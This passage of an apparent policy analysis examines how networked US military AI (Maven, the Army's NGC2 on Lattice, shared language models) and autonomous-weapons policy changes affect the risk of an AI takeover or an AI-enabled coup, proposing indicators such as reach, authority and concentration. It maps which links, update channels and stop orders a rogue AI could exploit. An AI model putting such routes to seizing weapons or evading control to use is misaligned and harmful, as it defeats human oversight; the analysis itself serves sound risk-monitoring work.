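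There is no official figure for how far weapons and command systems are networked. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for the effort to connect them in fiscal year 2025 without a framework for tracking progress. GAO still lists all three of its recommendations as open, including the one to create such a framework. An analyst who used spending to estimate how far the systems were connected would have badly overestimated it.

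Much of what holds the effort back also limits what an intruder or a rogue AI could reach. Command data tends to be highly classified, and each level of classification may be confined to particular networks. Contractors use incompatible proprietary interfaces. Two allies that each share data with the United States can't join the same network unless they have also agreed to share with each other. But nobody designed these obstacles to protect against takeover, and the Pentagon is working to remove them.

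### Maven as a data platform

Maven has come closer to a common network than the formal joint effort had by 2025. According to CSIS, the version used by Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources say the number has since grown significantly. Every combatant command uses the software (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). An official quoted by Harper put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026, half the September figure. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

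These numbers are counts of people and data feeds. Measuring reach, as defined here, would require knowing how many aircraft, launchers and drones Maven can pass orders to, and the Pentagon has not published that number.

Maven's authority grade for attacks is "recommend", because a user still orders each strike. But *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Stanley said in March that people used to move detections between eight or nine systems by hand. This was tedious, but each transfer gave somebody a chance to ask what a target was for. Combining the systems removed those chances without changing Maven's authority grade.

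Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A fault or hostile change in it could therefore affect supply as well as targeting.

Palantir is the main integrator, so concentration at this layer is close to 1. The company's reach also extends beyond the United States. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan) reports that NATO bought its own version of Maven in only six months, without a competition. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract in November 2026. A shared supplier might make it somewhat easier to control several countries at once, depending on whether a single update could reach every country's installation. A common supplier is much less dangerous than a common network if each government tests and installs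 its own updates.

### The Army's new command system and Lattice

The US Army is replacing its battlefield network with Next Generation Command and Control. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: applications for soldiers, a common source of data, computing hardware, and the radios and satellite links that carry messages. Of the $3.3 billion the Army requested for fiscal year 2026, about 89 per cent was for the hardware and the links. The spending should therefore extend the network's reach well before it increases the software's authority.

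The Army planned to give all four layers to the 4th Infantry Division in time for a large test in the summer of 2026, and to give part of the system to the 25th Infantry Division. Its tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. One of the 11 planned divisions would be a reach of 9 per cent, but that figure counts units that have the system rather than weapons the system can contact.

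Here too, announcements have been more optimistic than the evidence supports. On 4 August the Army described NGC2, its new battlefield command system, as ready to scale (Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Sixteen days later GAO reported that the Army had no schedule showing which units would get it in which year, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. By October the commander responsible for fielding it was saying the timing depended on resources (Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

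The Army has finished one of the 15 units, and whether it meets its 2032 goal depends on how many it completes each year. Army officials' cost figures are based on two units a year, and at that pace the remaining 14 would take until roughly the end of fiscal year 2033. The plan for fiscal year 2027 covers two new units and more work on the 25th Infantry Division. If the Army kept up three a year, it would finish in roughly fiscal year 2031.

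A network may also have less reach in a war than in an exercise. In early 2026, the Army's evaluators judged the communication links resilient but had not stressed them fully, and they left for later tests how jammed or broken links would affect the data layer.

The new system is built on Lattice, a software platform made by Anduril. In October Anduril won a five-year Army contract, with a ceiling of $1.8 billion, to extend the system to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). A week later nine companies received a combined $93.6 million to build applications for the system (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

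The concentration of these awards depends on how an analyst counts them. An analyst could assume that Anduril is not one of the nine and that the nine split their money equally.

| Method | Anduril's share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Count each company once | 10% | 0.10 |
| Use the contract's full value | 95% | 0.90 |
| Assume the Army spends a tenth of the maximum | 66% | 0.45 |

Counting companies is misleading, because the nine are building applications on a platform they don't control. The full value is also doubtful, since the Army may never spend it. Orders placed would give a better figure. The table leaves out Lockheed Martin, whose competing prototype went to the 25th Infantry Division. Army officials told GAO that having several vendors lets them revisit their choices.

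Lattice also runs on weapons. It links Altius drones so they can hunt as a group, in what Anduril calls teams "under the command of a single human operator". Lattice needs a separate authority grade for each function because it appears to command how the drones move and coordinate but only to recommend attacks, if the chief executive's 2023 account still holds. No public source establishes whether the Army's command system can give orders to Altius drones. If it could, one company's software would both advise the commander and steer the weapon, and the people approving attacks would be the main independent check.

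### Shared AI models

Until this year, the Pentagon's classified networks relied on a single large language model, Anthropic's Claude, so their concentration score was 1, the highest possible. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

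It fell because of a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted to keep terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use them for any lawful purpose, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

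The dispute was an unplanned test of how quickly a military can replace a model. By 10 September, more than six months after the designation, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. Maven had moved some months earlier, and its users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Six months would be far too slow if the Pentagon came to suspect a model in the middle of a crisis, though switching should be faster now that several models have been through security work. A useful indicator is the number of hours a unit needs to return to normal operation after testers switch off its main model without warning.

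Pentagon staff use a portal called GenAI.mil on unclassified networks. It had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). It offered only Google's Gemini until 31 August, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok. An official said in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) that the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. The Pentagon has not published each model's share of use. Equal shares would give a concentration score (the sum of the squared shares) of 0.33, but if Gemini kept 80 per cent and the others had 10 per cent each, the score would be 0.66. Even a score of 0.33 could make the department look more diversified than it is, since models trained on similar data may have the same faults.

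Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list five ways a supplier can influence military decisions. It can build limits on use into the model, change the model through updates, threaten to withdraw it, keep records that the military can't see, and gradually shape the habits of the staff who use it. They propose asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. They also want state-owned software to control whether any model's output leads to action, so that every model's authority stays at "recommend" and none can trigger force directly. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested the design.

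Wei and Shu treat a supplier's leverage as a threat to the state. It can also be a human check on the state, because the company's managers and engineers can refuse to support an unlawful operation. Replaceable models weaken that check, since a government can switch to a supplier with fewer objections. Replaceability therefore seems more useful against a treacherous AI, which people could switch off without disarming themselves, than against a corrupt leader.

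### Disconnection as a safeguard

Militaries can lower the readings deliberately, and each way of doing it has a price.

| Barrier | Measure it lowers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Reach | Slower sharing between units and with allies |
| Firing control at the weapon | Authority | Somebody has to be there to use it |
| Fibre-optic cable | Reach | A pilot at the other end of the cable |
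| Replaceable models | Concentration | Security and integration work for every model |

A firing control is more reliable when software can't operate it. If a physical switch controls the automatic mode of a warship's close-in defensive gun, a network could warn the crew of a missile but couldn't turn the gun on. If the mode is a software setting, anyone who controlled the software could change it. The workers at the Mesquite shell plant tore out the remote-access hardware, which is more reliable than disabling remote access in software.

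Steckler describes two ways to counter jamming, fibre-optic cable and onboard autonomy. Both take a drone off the network and so give it a live reach of zero, but only the cable keeps its pilot in control. An analyst who looked only at reach would rate the two as equally safe, so reach has to appear beside each weapon's autonomy grade.

Connected forces can also lose the ability to work without the network. The Army plans to retire some of its older communications and computing equipment over 30 months as the new system arrives. The new system should work without a connection to the cloud, but if it failed altogether, the Army would have fewer backups. Testers could switch off the common network for a week during an exercise and count the crewed units that can still move, communicate and fight. Those units could resist somebody who had taken over the network. If 40 of 50 battalions passed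 this test today and only 15 passed after the change, the force would have become much easier to paralyse, even if its weapons were no more autonomous.

### Links that let people stop a weapon

A serious drawback of disconnecting weapons is that commanders can't supervise or recall them. A commander who sees a drone heading for the wrong building needs a link to call it off. The Pentagon's 2024 requirements for joint command list 12 functions, which include monitoring operations and managing the rules of engagement, according to GAO's summary. Shared displays also let more people see what is happening, and some of them may object.

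The size of the trade-off depends on how secure the links are. Suppose an army has 10,000 autonomous drones and a 10 per cent chance each year of launching 100 of them by mistake. Without links, an average of ten drones a year would attack in error. With links that stop 95 per cent of these attacks, the average falls to 0.5. But the links also create some yearly chance, p, of losing control of all 10,000 drones, which adds 10,000 × p to the average. The two averages are equal when p is 0.00095, just under one in a thousand. Nobody knows p for a real force. Losing control of a whole army at once is also much worse than losing control of the same number of drones in separate accidents, so the acceptable p should be lower than this.

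A link that can stop an attack but can't start one might be better. It would preserve recall, and anyone who seized it would gain no new firepower. It would still be dangerous, because Davidson's plotter wins with a tenth of the army if the other nine tenths stand down, and a universal stop order could make them stand down. Limiting how many weapons any one stop order can reach would reduce that danger. Analysts should therefore report the reach of stop orders separately from the reach of attack orders, and record the largest number of weapons that one person or program could halt at once.

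## Tracking changes in doctrine and policy on autonomous engagement

A defence secretary can change a rule much faster than an army can rebuild its network, which takes years. According to Just Security, some American weapons that could run autonomously are semi-autonomous only because policy requires it. Changing the policy to allow autonomous operation would increase the number of autonomous weapons without anyone buying or modifying one.

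Policy documents are also easier to get than data on weapons. But officials tend to present every change as improving both speed and safety, so an analyst needs a consistent way to record what each change did.

### Coding a policy change

Five codes cover most changes. The examples are invented.

| Code | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Widens permission | May forces now do something that an earlier rule prevented? | Drones may attack vehicles without approval for each one |
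| Removes a review | Can fewer people block a weapon before troops get it? | Lawyers no longer check software updates |
| Cuts testing | Will testers do less before a weapon or update goes out? | Simulation replaces a live trial |
| Delegates authority | Can somebody more junior now decide? | A colonel may switch on a mode that used to need a general |
| Adds a limit | Does the rule forbid something, or attach a new condition to it? | Every drone must have an abort control |

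Some rules make the results more consistent:

- Code each provision separately, because one document can loosen some rules and tighten others.
- Compare the new text with the text it replaces, and ignore the press release.
- Record whether the change is a speech, a proposal, an order or a law. Congress can stop a department from reversing a law, but the department can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes.
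- Note separately how the change affects a corrupt leader and how it affects an AI that has taken over the software. The two effects can point in opposite directions.

### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense has issued two versions of the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The first, from November 2012, required three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The second, from January 2023, kept that structure but changed many of the details.

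| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military approver | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice Chairman | Delegates authority |
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft | Senior review | No senior review if the targets are equipment | Removes a review |
| Tests when an update creates a new operating state | Always | As the Pentagon's testing office directs | Cuts testing |
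| Bounds on each attack | Time | Time and area | Adds a limit |
| Approved weapons that change substantially | Nothing explicit about a second review | New senior review | Adds a limit |
| Waivers for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception | Unclear |

The testing row is debatable because other paragraphs of the 2023 version still call for rigorous tests after any change. The waiver row is similarly unclear. The 2023 waiver clause no longer rules out waiving the legal review, but a separate paragraph, which the clause does not mention, requires one.

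Three of these changes loosen the policy and two tighten it, but the difference between those counts is meaningless. Experts disagreed about how much had changed. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change". An introduction to Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the revision the first major update since 2012.

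A new procedure can also speed up development of the weapons it regulates. The 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to advise programme managers on whether a weapon needs review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that these additions made the policy more helpful to people developing such weapons, without imposing major new limits.

A useful indicator is the number of senior officials who can each block a weapon under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. That number rose from three in the 2012 version to four in the 2023 version, because one under secretary now decides before development and another before fielding. Any of the four can also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the whole process.

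If each official independently had a 20 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous weapon, three officials would block it 49 per cent of the time and four would block it 59 per cent of the time. If somebody sought a waiver, the chance of blocking the weapon would fall to about 20 per cent. The officials' decisions are probably not independent, since the president nominates all of them.

### The AI strategy and the Anthropic dispute

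NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that an AI strategy issued by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in January 2026 encouraged the military to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy also told the department to obtain AI on terms that allow any lawful use. This widened the permitted uses of AI without changing the rules for soldiers, because suppliers could no longer add restrictions of their own.

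Anthropic's refusal to drop two of its restrictions tested the policy within weeks, though the company was reportedly willing to adapt its terms in other ways. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that the best current models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the same report. On the public record, the dispute was therefore over permission for future use.

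The Pentagon rejected the company's terms on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls this a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That inference seems too strong, because a government can reasonably object to a company setting limits on its armed forces and still set strict limits in its own rules.

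### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished a version and kept it internal. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules might never be published. Until a new version is public, outside analysts can't record what changed, and the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

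The memorandum's own language is a poor basis for recording policy changes. A hasty coder might record "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" as removing a review, and the requirement that AI systems be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, as a limit. Both passages are instructions to people who will write rules later.

Another provision, which took effect more directly, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would make it harder for a hostile AI to reach weapons through a supplier's updates. It would also stop a supplier from switching off its software during an unlawful operation. The provision should therefore be recorded as lowering the risk of an AI takeover and raising the risk of an AI-enabled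 coup.

The other provision rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from taking people out of the loop in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other American policies still keep people involved in that decision, so the practical effect may be small, but the rescission belongs in the series because it removed a limit.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking, among other things, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He argued that the United States could lose access to bases abroad after an accident, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one by tricking hastily fielded weapons. He asked for answers by 26 June.

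Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusted the military to put reliability first. Commanders' strong incentive to avoid weapons that hit their own troops protects mainly against accidents. A reliable weapon will also work well for anyone who seizes control of it, and preventing such use depends on who can give the weapon orders.

### The defence bills and the testing office

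In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put tighter rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the FY2027 defence authorisation act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a record of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use in nuclear targeting.

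The draft's most important provision for an analyst may be the one that would write the directive's existing review process into law. It would change nothing at first, but a rewritten directive could no longer abolish the process. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and generally endorsed lethal autonomous weapons.

The House committee's version is less detailed but broader in one respect. It would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive applies only to weapons, which probably excludes most of the software that ranks targets for people to attack. CSIS similarly argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would bring targeting software such as Maven under review, along with the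 drones it helps to direct.

In July the Arms Control Association was unsure whether the Senate's rules would survive to final passage. The rules should stay in the series as proposals until they are part of a signed act.

The Senate draft would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against realistic enemies. The administration's FY2027 request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink from 94 people to 46.

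Suppose the office could properly evaluate 12 weapons a year before the cut, and its capacity fell in proportion to its budget. It could then evaluate four a year. If the number of weapons needing evaluation doubled to 24, it could evaluate only one in six. The directive would still require rigorous testing, so an analyst who read only the rules would record no change. The 2023 wording makes this worse because it lets the same office decide which new operating states need extra tests.

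### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would also set up a component command under it (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

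The plan has dates that an analyst can check. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets these:

- 31 December 2026: officials consult Congress on the command's powers.
- 7 January 2027: the Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander.
- 1 October 2027: the command reaches initial operational capability, meaning that it can begin some of its work.

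A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the memo adds that if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could therefore gain some powers without a new law, and a series that tracks only statutes would miss them.

For takeover risk, the main question is whether the commander will control drones in operations or mostly buy them and train their crews. If US armed drones were spread evenly over the 11 existing commands, each commander would control about 9 per cent of them. If the new command took half, its commander would control more than five times that share. The memo's mission statement includes both building and sustaining uncrewed systems and delivering "persistent combat power", so it could fit either role. The similar command that the Senate committee proposed in June would have a role in operations.

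Similar names make it easy to count one organisation twice. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the drone office in the FY2027 budget request, already existed when Hegseth announced the command. Reports of an "Autonomous Warfare Command" appeared in April 2026, five months before his announcement. That body needs its own row unless a document connects it to the command Hegseth announced.

### The American series

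| Date | Document | Main change | Code | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Directive 3000.09 | Senior review of most autonomous weapons | Adds a limit | Replaced |
| January 2023 | Revised directive | Several changes in both directions | Mixed | Latest public version |
| December 2025 | FY2026 defence act | Congress must hear of waivers | Adds a limit | Law |
| January 2026 | AI strategy | Suppliers must accept any lawful use | Widens permission | Issued |
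| 2026 | FY2027 budget request | Testing office loses two-thirds of its budget | Cuts testing | Requested |
| June 2026 | NSPM-11 | New directive within 90 days | None until a text appears | No public text |
| June 2026 | NSPM-11 | Suppliers may not be able to disable military AI | Widens permission | Issued |
| June 2026 | Senate committee bill | Abort controls, target records, nuclear ban | Adds a limit | Proposed |
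| September 2026 | Autonomous Warfare Command | New headquarters may receive delegated powers | Delegates authority | Planned for October 2027 |
| November 2026 | Counter-drone guidance | Faster approval of weapons that stop drones | Removes a review (provisional) | Issued |

The last row is provisional because speeding up a review does not necessarily remove anyone from it. Hegseth also replaced the guidance with a "corrected copy" soon after issuing it, which shows why analysts should save every version of a document (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

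Five of the ten rows date from June 2026 or later, and only two cover the years before 2025. This partly reflects a real acceleration, but recent memos and drafts are also still easy to find, while many minor ones from the 2010s were never reported on. Counting only documents of the same rank, such as directives and laws, would give a better measure of the pace of change.

### Ukraine, China, Russia and the United Nations

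Ukraine's wartime changes have mostly sped up the approval and supply of drones. Before the full-scale invasion, getting a new drone approved for military use could take years. The government has cut this to weeks or months in many cases. Frontline units can also order drones directly through an online market run by Brave1, the government's defence technology programme. These changes count as cutting testing and delegating authority, but they apply to drones in general, and nearly all of Ukraine's drones still have pilots. A change of the same size to the American review of autonomous weapons would matter more for takeover risk.

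China's published position on autonomous weapons gives an analyst very little information about what its forces may do, because the ban it supports would cover almost no existing weapon. In 2018, China told a UN meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition of such weapons requires, among other traits, that they be impossible to stop once started and able to evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Even Harpy would not fit this definition, because it does not learn.

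Russia has argued for years that existing law is sufficient and has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. That position has barely changed while Russia has put drones such as the V2U into combat, so it is a poor indicator of Russian practice.

The main UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for that resolution and against the next one in 2025. A changed vote is easy to observe and harder to dismiss than a speech, but neither resolution was legally binding.

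The Geneva group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. The American table has no row for that conference, and an analyst adding one should work from its final document. A new mandate to continue talks would get no code. A treaty would count as a limit only for the states that joined it, and those with the most autonomous weapons might well not join.

### Whether policy leads or follows

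Policy is most useful as a warning if it changes before the weapons do. Comparing dates gives a mixed answer.

| Case | Policy | Fielding | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated air and missile defence | Directive, 2012 | 1980s or earlier | Fielding, by more than 20 years |
| Weapons that need senior review | Directive, 2012 | No weapon known to have had a review by 2019 | Policy, by at least seven years |
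| Replicator drones | Revised directive, January 2023 | Hundreds delivered by August 2025 | Policy, by up to two and a half years |
| Language models in targeting | House committee bill, June 2026 | War in Iran, earlier in 2026 | Fielding |
| Language models inside autonomous weapons | Contract dispute, February 2026 | None publicly known | Policy |

Policy came first in three of the five cases, but the list is small and hand-picked, so the ratio has no significance. The Replicator case is also weak because some of its drones were semi-autonomous and would not have needed the directive's senior review.

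The dates also don't show what caused what. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) suggests that the plan to field thousands of drones was putting pressure on the policy. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* reports that, in a hearing on the FY2027 request, Senator Joni Ernst pointed to the huge increase proposed for drones and said that policy was where "we probably lag behind". If spending plans drive policy, budget requests may give an earlier warning than policy changes do.

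The table still shows a plausible pattern. Policy tended to come before fielding when an existing rule covered the type of weapon, since somebody had to apply for permission. Fielding came first when no rule applied yet, as with missile defence before 2012 and targeting software today. A lack of policy activity is therefore more reassuring about familiar weapons than about new kinds of software.

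### Missing bans and missing waivers

The United States has never banned autonomous weapons, so observers cannot use the repeal of a ban to tell when it began to rely on them. The lack of a ban also does not show that it has many such weapons. For years its policy permitted them but, as far as outsiders could tell, the country had not used that permission.

A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but its 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment".

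The record of reviews is just as thin. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Nobody may have been building such weapons, or programme managers may have been designing theirs to fit an exemption or avoiding an unfamiliar process. Officials have since become less forthcoming. In 2023 one would not comment on individual systems, Human Rights Watch reported. Later that year the Pentagon still would not discuss which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

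Waivers are now better documented, though mostly out of public view. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the law, which requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The law allows a classified annex and does not require anyone to publish the notice. A weapon that fits one of the directive's exemptions needs no waiver at all.

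A short calculation shows how little an empty record is worth. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the Pentagon issued a waiver this year, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would have heard about it. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 26 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26

If the public had a 90 per cent chance of hearing, the same silence would lower the probability to about 4 per cent. The committees could give the public that chance by publishing the number of notices they receive each year, which would not reveal any weapon.

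## Finding the data and allowing for what is secret

None of the indicators has a complete public source, so the table lists the best source for each. Most of these sources are American, because other major militaries publish less.

| Indicator | Best public source | How often | Main bias | What is secret or unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a human in the loop | Audits and press accounts of exercises | Irregular | Exercises are easier than wars | Rules of engagement, staffing of targeting teams |
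| Weapon autonomy grades | Makers' statements and wreckage | Irregular | Makers shade claims to suit sales | Software modes, senior reviews |
| Drones per operator | Soldiers' and reporters' accounts | Irregular | The best-known units get the attention | Staffing of most units |
| Uncrewed share of spending | Pentagon budget exhibits | Yearly | Requests exceed deliveries | Contents of classified lines |
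| Labour hours per munition | Inspectors' reports, company staffing plans | Irregular | Plans assume that the plant works | Staffing and stoppage logs |
| Repair hours and endurance | GAO and Pentagon testing reports | Roughly yearly | Broken aircraft drop out of the average | Stocks of drones and spares |
| Network reach and authority | GAO reports, contract notices | Irregular | Counts of users stand in for counts of weapons | Which software can command which weapon |
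| Policy changes | Directives, bills and laws | As issued | Text differs from practice | Annexes and waivers |
| People whom AI systems cannot do without | None, only general labour statistics | – | Job titles hide who is essential | Nobody seems to have made the count |

The last row is the most worrying, since that count is one of the two thresholds most worth tracking.

### What the public record leaves out

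The Pentagon's procurement and research lists contain lines named only "Classified Programs", with an amount and no description. Suppose that $20 billion of a $200 billion public equipment budget is spent on uncrewed systems, and that classified lines add another $40 billion to the total budget. The uncrewed share of the public budget is 10 per cent, but the true share could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if none of the classified money is for uncrewed systems, to 25 per cent, if all of it is.

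Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. The White House budget office's 2025 guidance, memorandum M-25-21, exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from this requirement, and it does not cover AI in national security systems. The Pentagon has made its own counts, and GAO reported in 2022 that an unclassified one had found at least 685 AI projects. The number of projects is a poor measure of how many jobs depend on them.

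The U.S. Congress gets more information than the public does. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, part of that year's defence act, requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees annual lists of the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that got a waiver, those under review and those refused. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* adds legal reviews, so the lists should also show whether anyone waived these reviews, which the 2023 directive leaves unclear. The lists must be unclassified apart from an optional classified annex, but neither law requires anyone to publish them.

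The first set was due by 31 December 2025. Three months later, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or already had such weapons. Just Security found no reports that American forces had deployed offensive ones, and no direct Pentagon statement that they had not. An earlier law also requires the Pentagon to tell the committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, so they may already know of a new version while outsiders are still working from the 2023 text. Outsiders also can't see NSPM-11's classified annex.

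Rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire, are mostly secret. Only part of the Joint Chiefs' standing rules, which date from 2005, is public. Steckler writes that rules for autonomous systems do not exist yet. He is well placed to judge, as an Army aviation officer who interviewed defence officials, but most outsiders couldn't tell whether such rules are unwritten or classified. The time troops wait for clearance to fire is indirect evidence of the rules. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If veterans of later wars reported waits of a few seconds, an analyst could infer that the checks had become less thorough without seeing the rules.

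Companies hold most of the data on software and factory staffing. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information as well as classified material. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, an agency no longer has to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

Contact between the Pentagon and Congress has also become more restricted. In a memo of 15 October 2025, the Department of War (2025) told nearly all its personnel to get approval from a central office before any official contact with Congress, and to send legally required reports through the same office. AJC's *Hegseth changes policy on how Pentagon officials communicate with Congress* (2025) reports that agencies and military branches previously managed their own contacts, and quotes the Pentagon's spokesman calling the change a "pragmatic step" towards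 accuracy and transparency. The memo exempts the inspector general and does not change whistleblower protections. It also demanded a list of every office that had "issued read-ons" to members of Congress, which normally means giving them access to a restricted programme. The memo does not cancel any reports, but lawmakers are now probably less likely to hear from an officer whose account differs from the official one.

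### What outsiders can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage and chips | Sensors, processor, suppliers, sometimes software | Which mode the crew used |
| Satellite images of factories | New buildings, lorries, cars in the car park | What the machines inside do |
| Contract notices | What the buyer wanted and from whom | Whether it arrived or worked |
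| Job advertisements | Skills, shifts and sites | How many people the firm hired |
| Combat video | Type of weapon, place, often the date | Who chose the target |
| Arms registers | Major weapons bought from abroad | Home production, operating mode |

A drone's chips limit what it can do. Investigators found Nvidia processors in Russian drones, which shows that those drones could run image-recognition software, but not that they were using it to choose targets. A missing chip is stronger evidence, because a drone with no processor able to recognise images can't be picking its own targets by sight.

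The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's investigation into breaches of an arms embargo (2021) shows how much outsiders can learn and how people hide activity from them. Satellite images, first posted on social media, showed the number of vehicles at an Egyptian airbase rising from none on 24 April 2020 to 336 on 7 June. But ships in Libyan ports stopped unloading during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites passed over in daylight, or unloaded only at night. Crews also stacked containers around the edges of the deck to block the view. The panel noted that an image could show the type of aircraft but not who was operating it.

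The panel couldn't see the cargo on Russian military flights to Libya, so it calculated an upper limit. It traced at least 505 flights in 2020, which could have carried 23,328 tonnes if fully loaded. It also kept a list of 12 warning signs for ships, such as switching off the tracking transponder or changing names often, and required several before it treated a ship as suspicious. A dataset of weapons could similarly accept a grade only when two independent kinds of evidence support it.

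Satellite images can give a rough estimate of factory labour. Suppose they show 400 cars in a shell plant's car park on each shift one year and 200 two years later, while the same number of loaded lorries leaves each week. Labour per shell has probably about halved, unless the firm has started bringing workers in by bus.

Contract notices tend to reveal most about the system being replaced, because the buyer has to explain what is wrong with it. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an August notice seeking software to help classify documents. The notice described the existing process as "manual, human-intensive" with high error rates, which is good evidence that people still did the work that summer. Job advertisements can also show that people still do the work. A supposedly unstaffed plant still has staff if it keeps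 advertising for night-shift technicians, although some firms leave advertisements up after filling the post.

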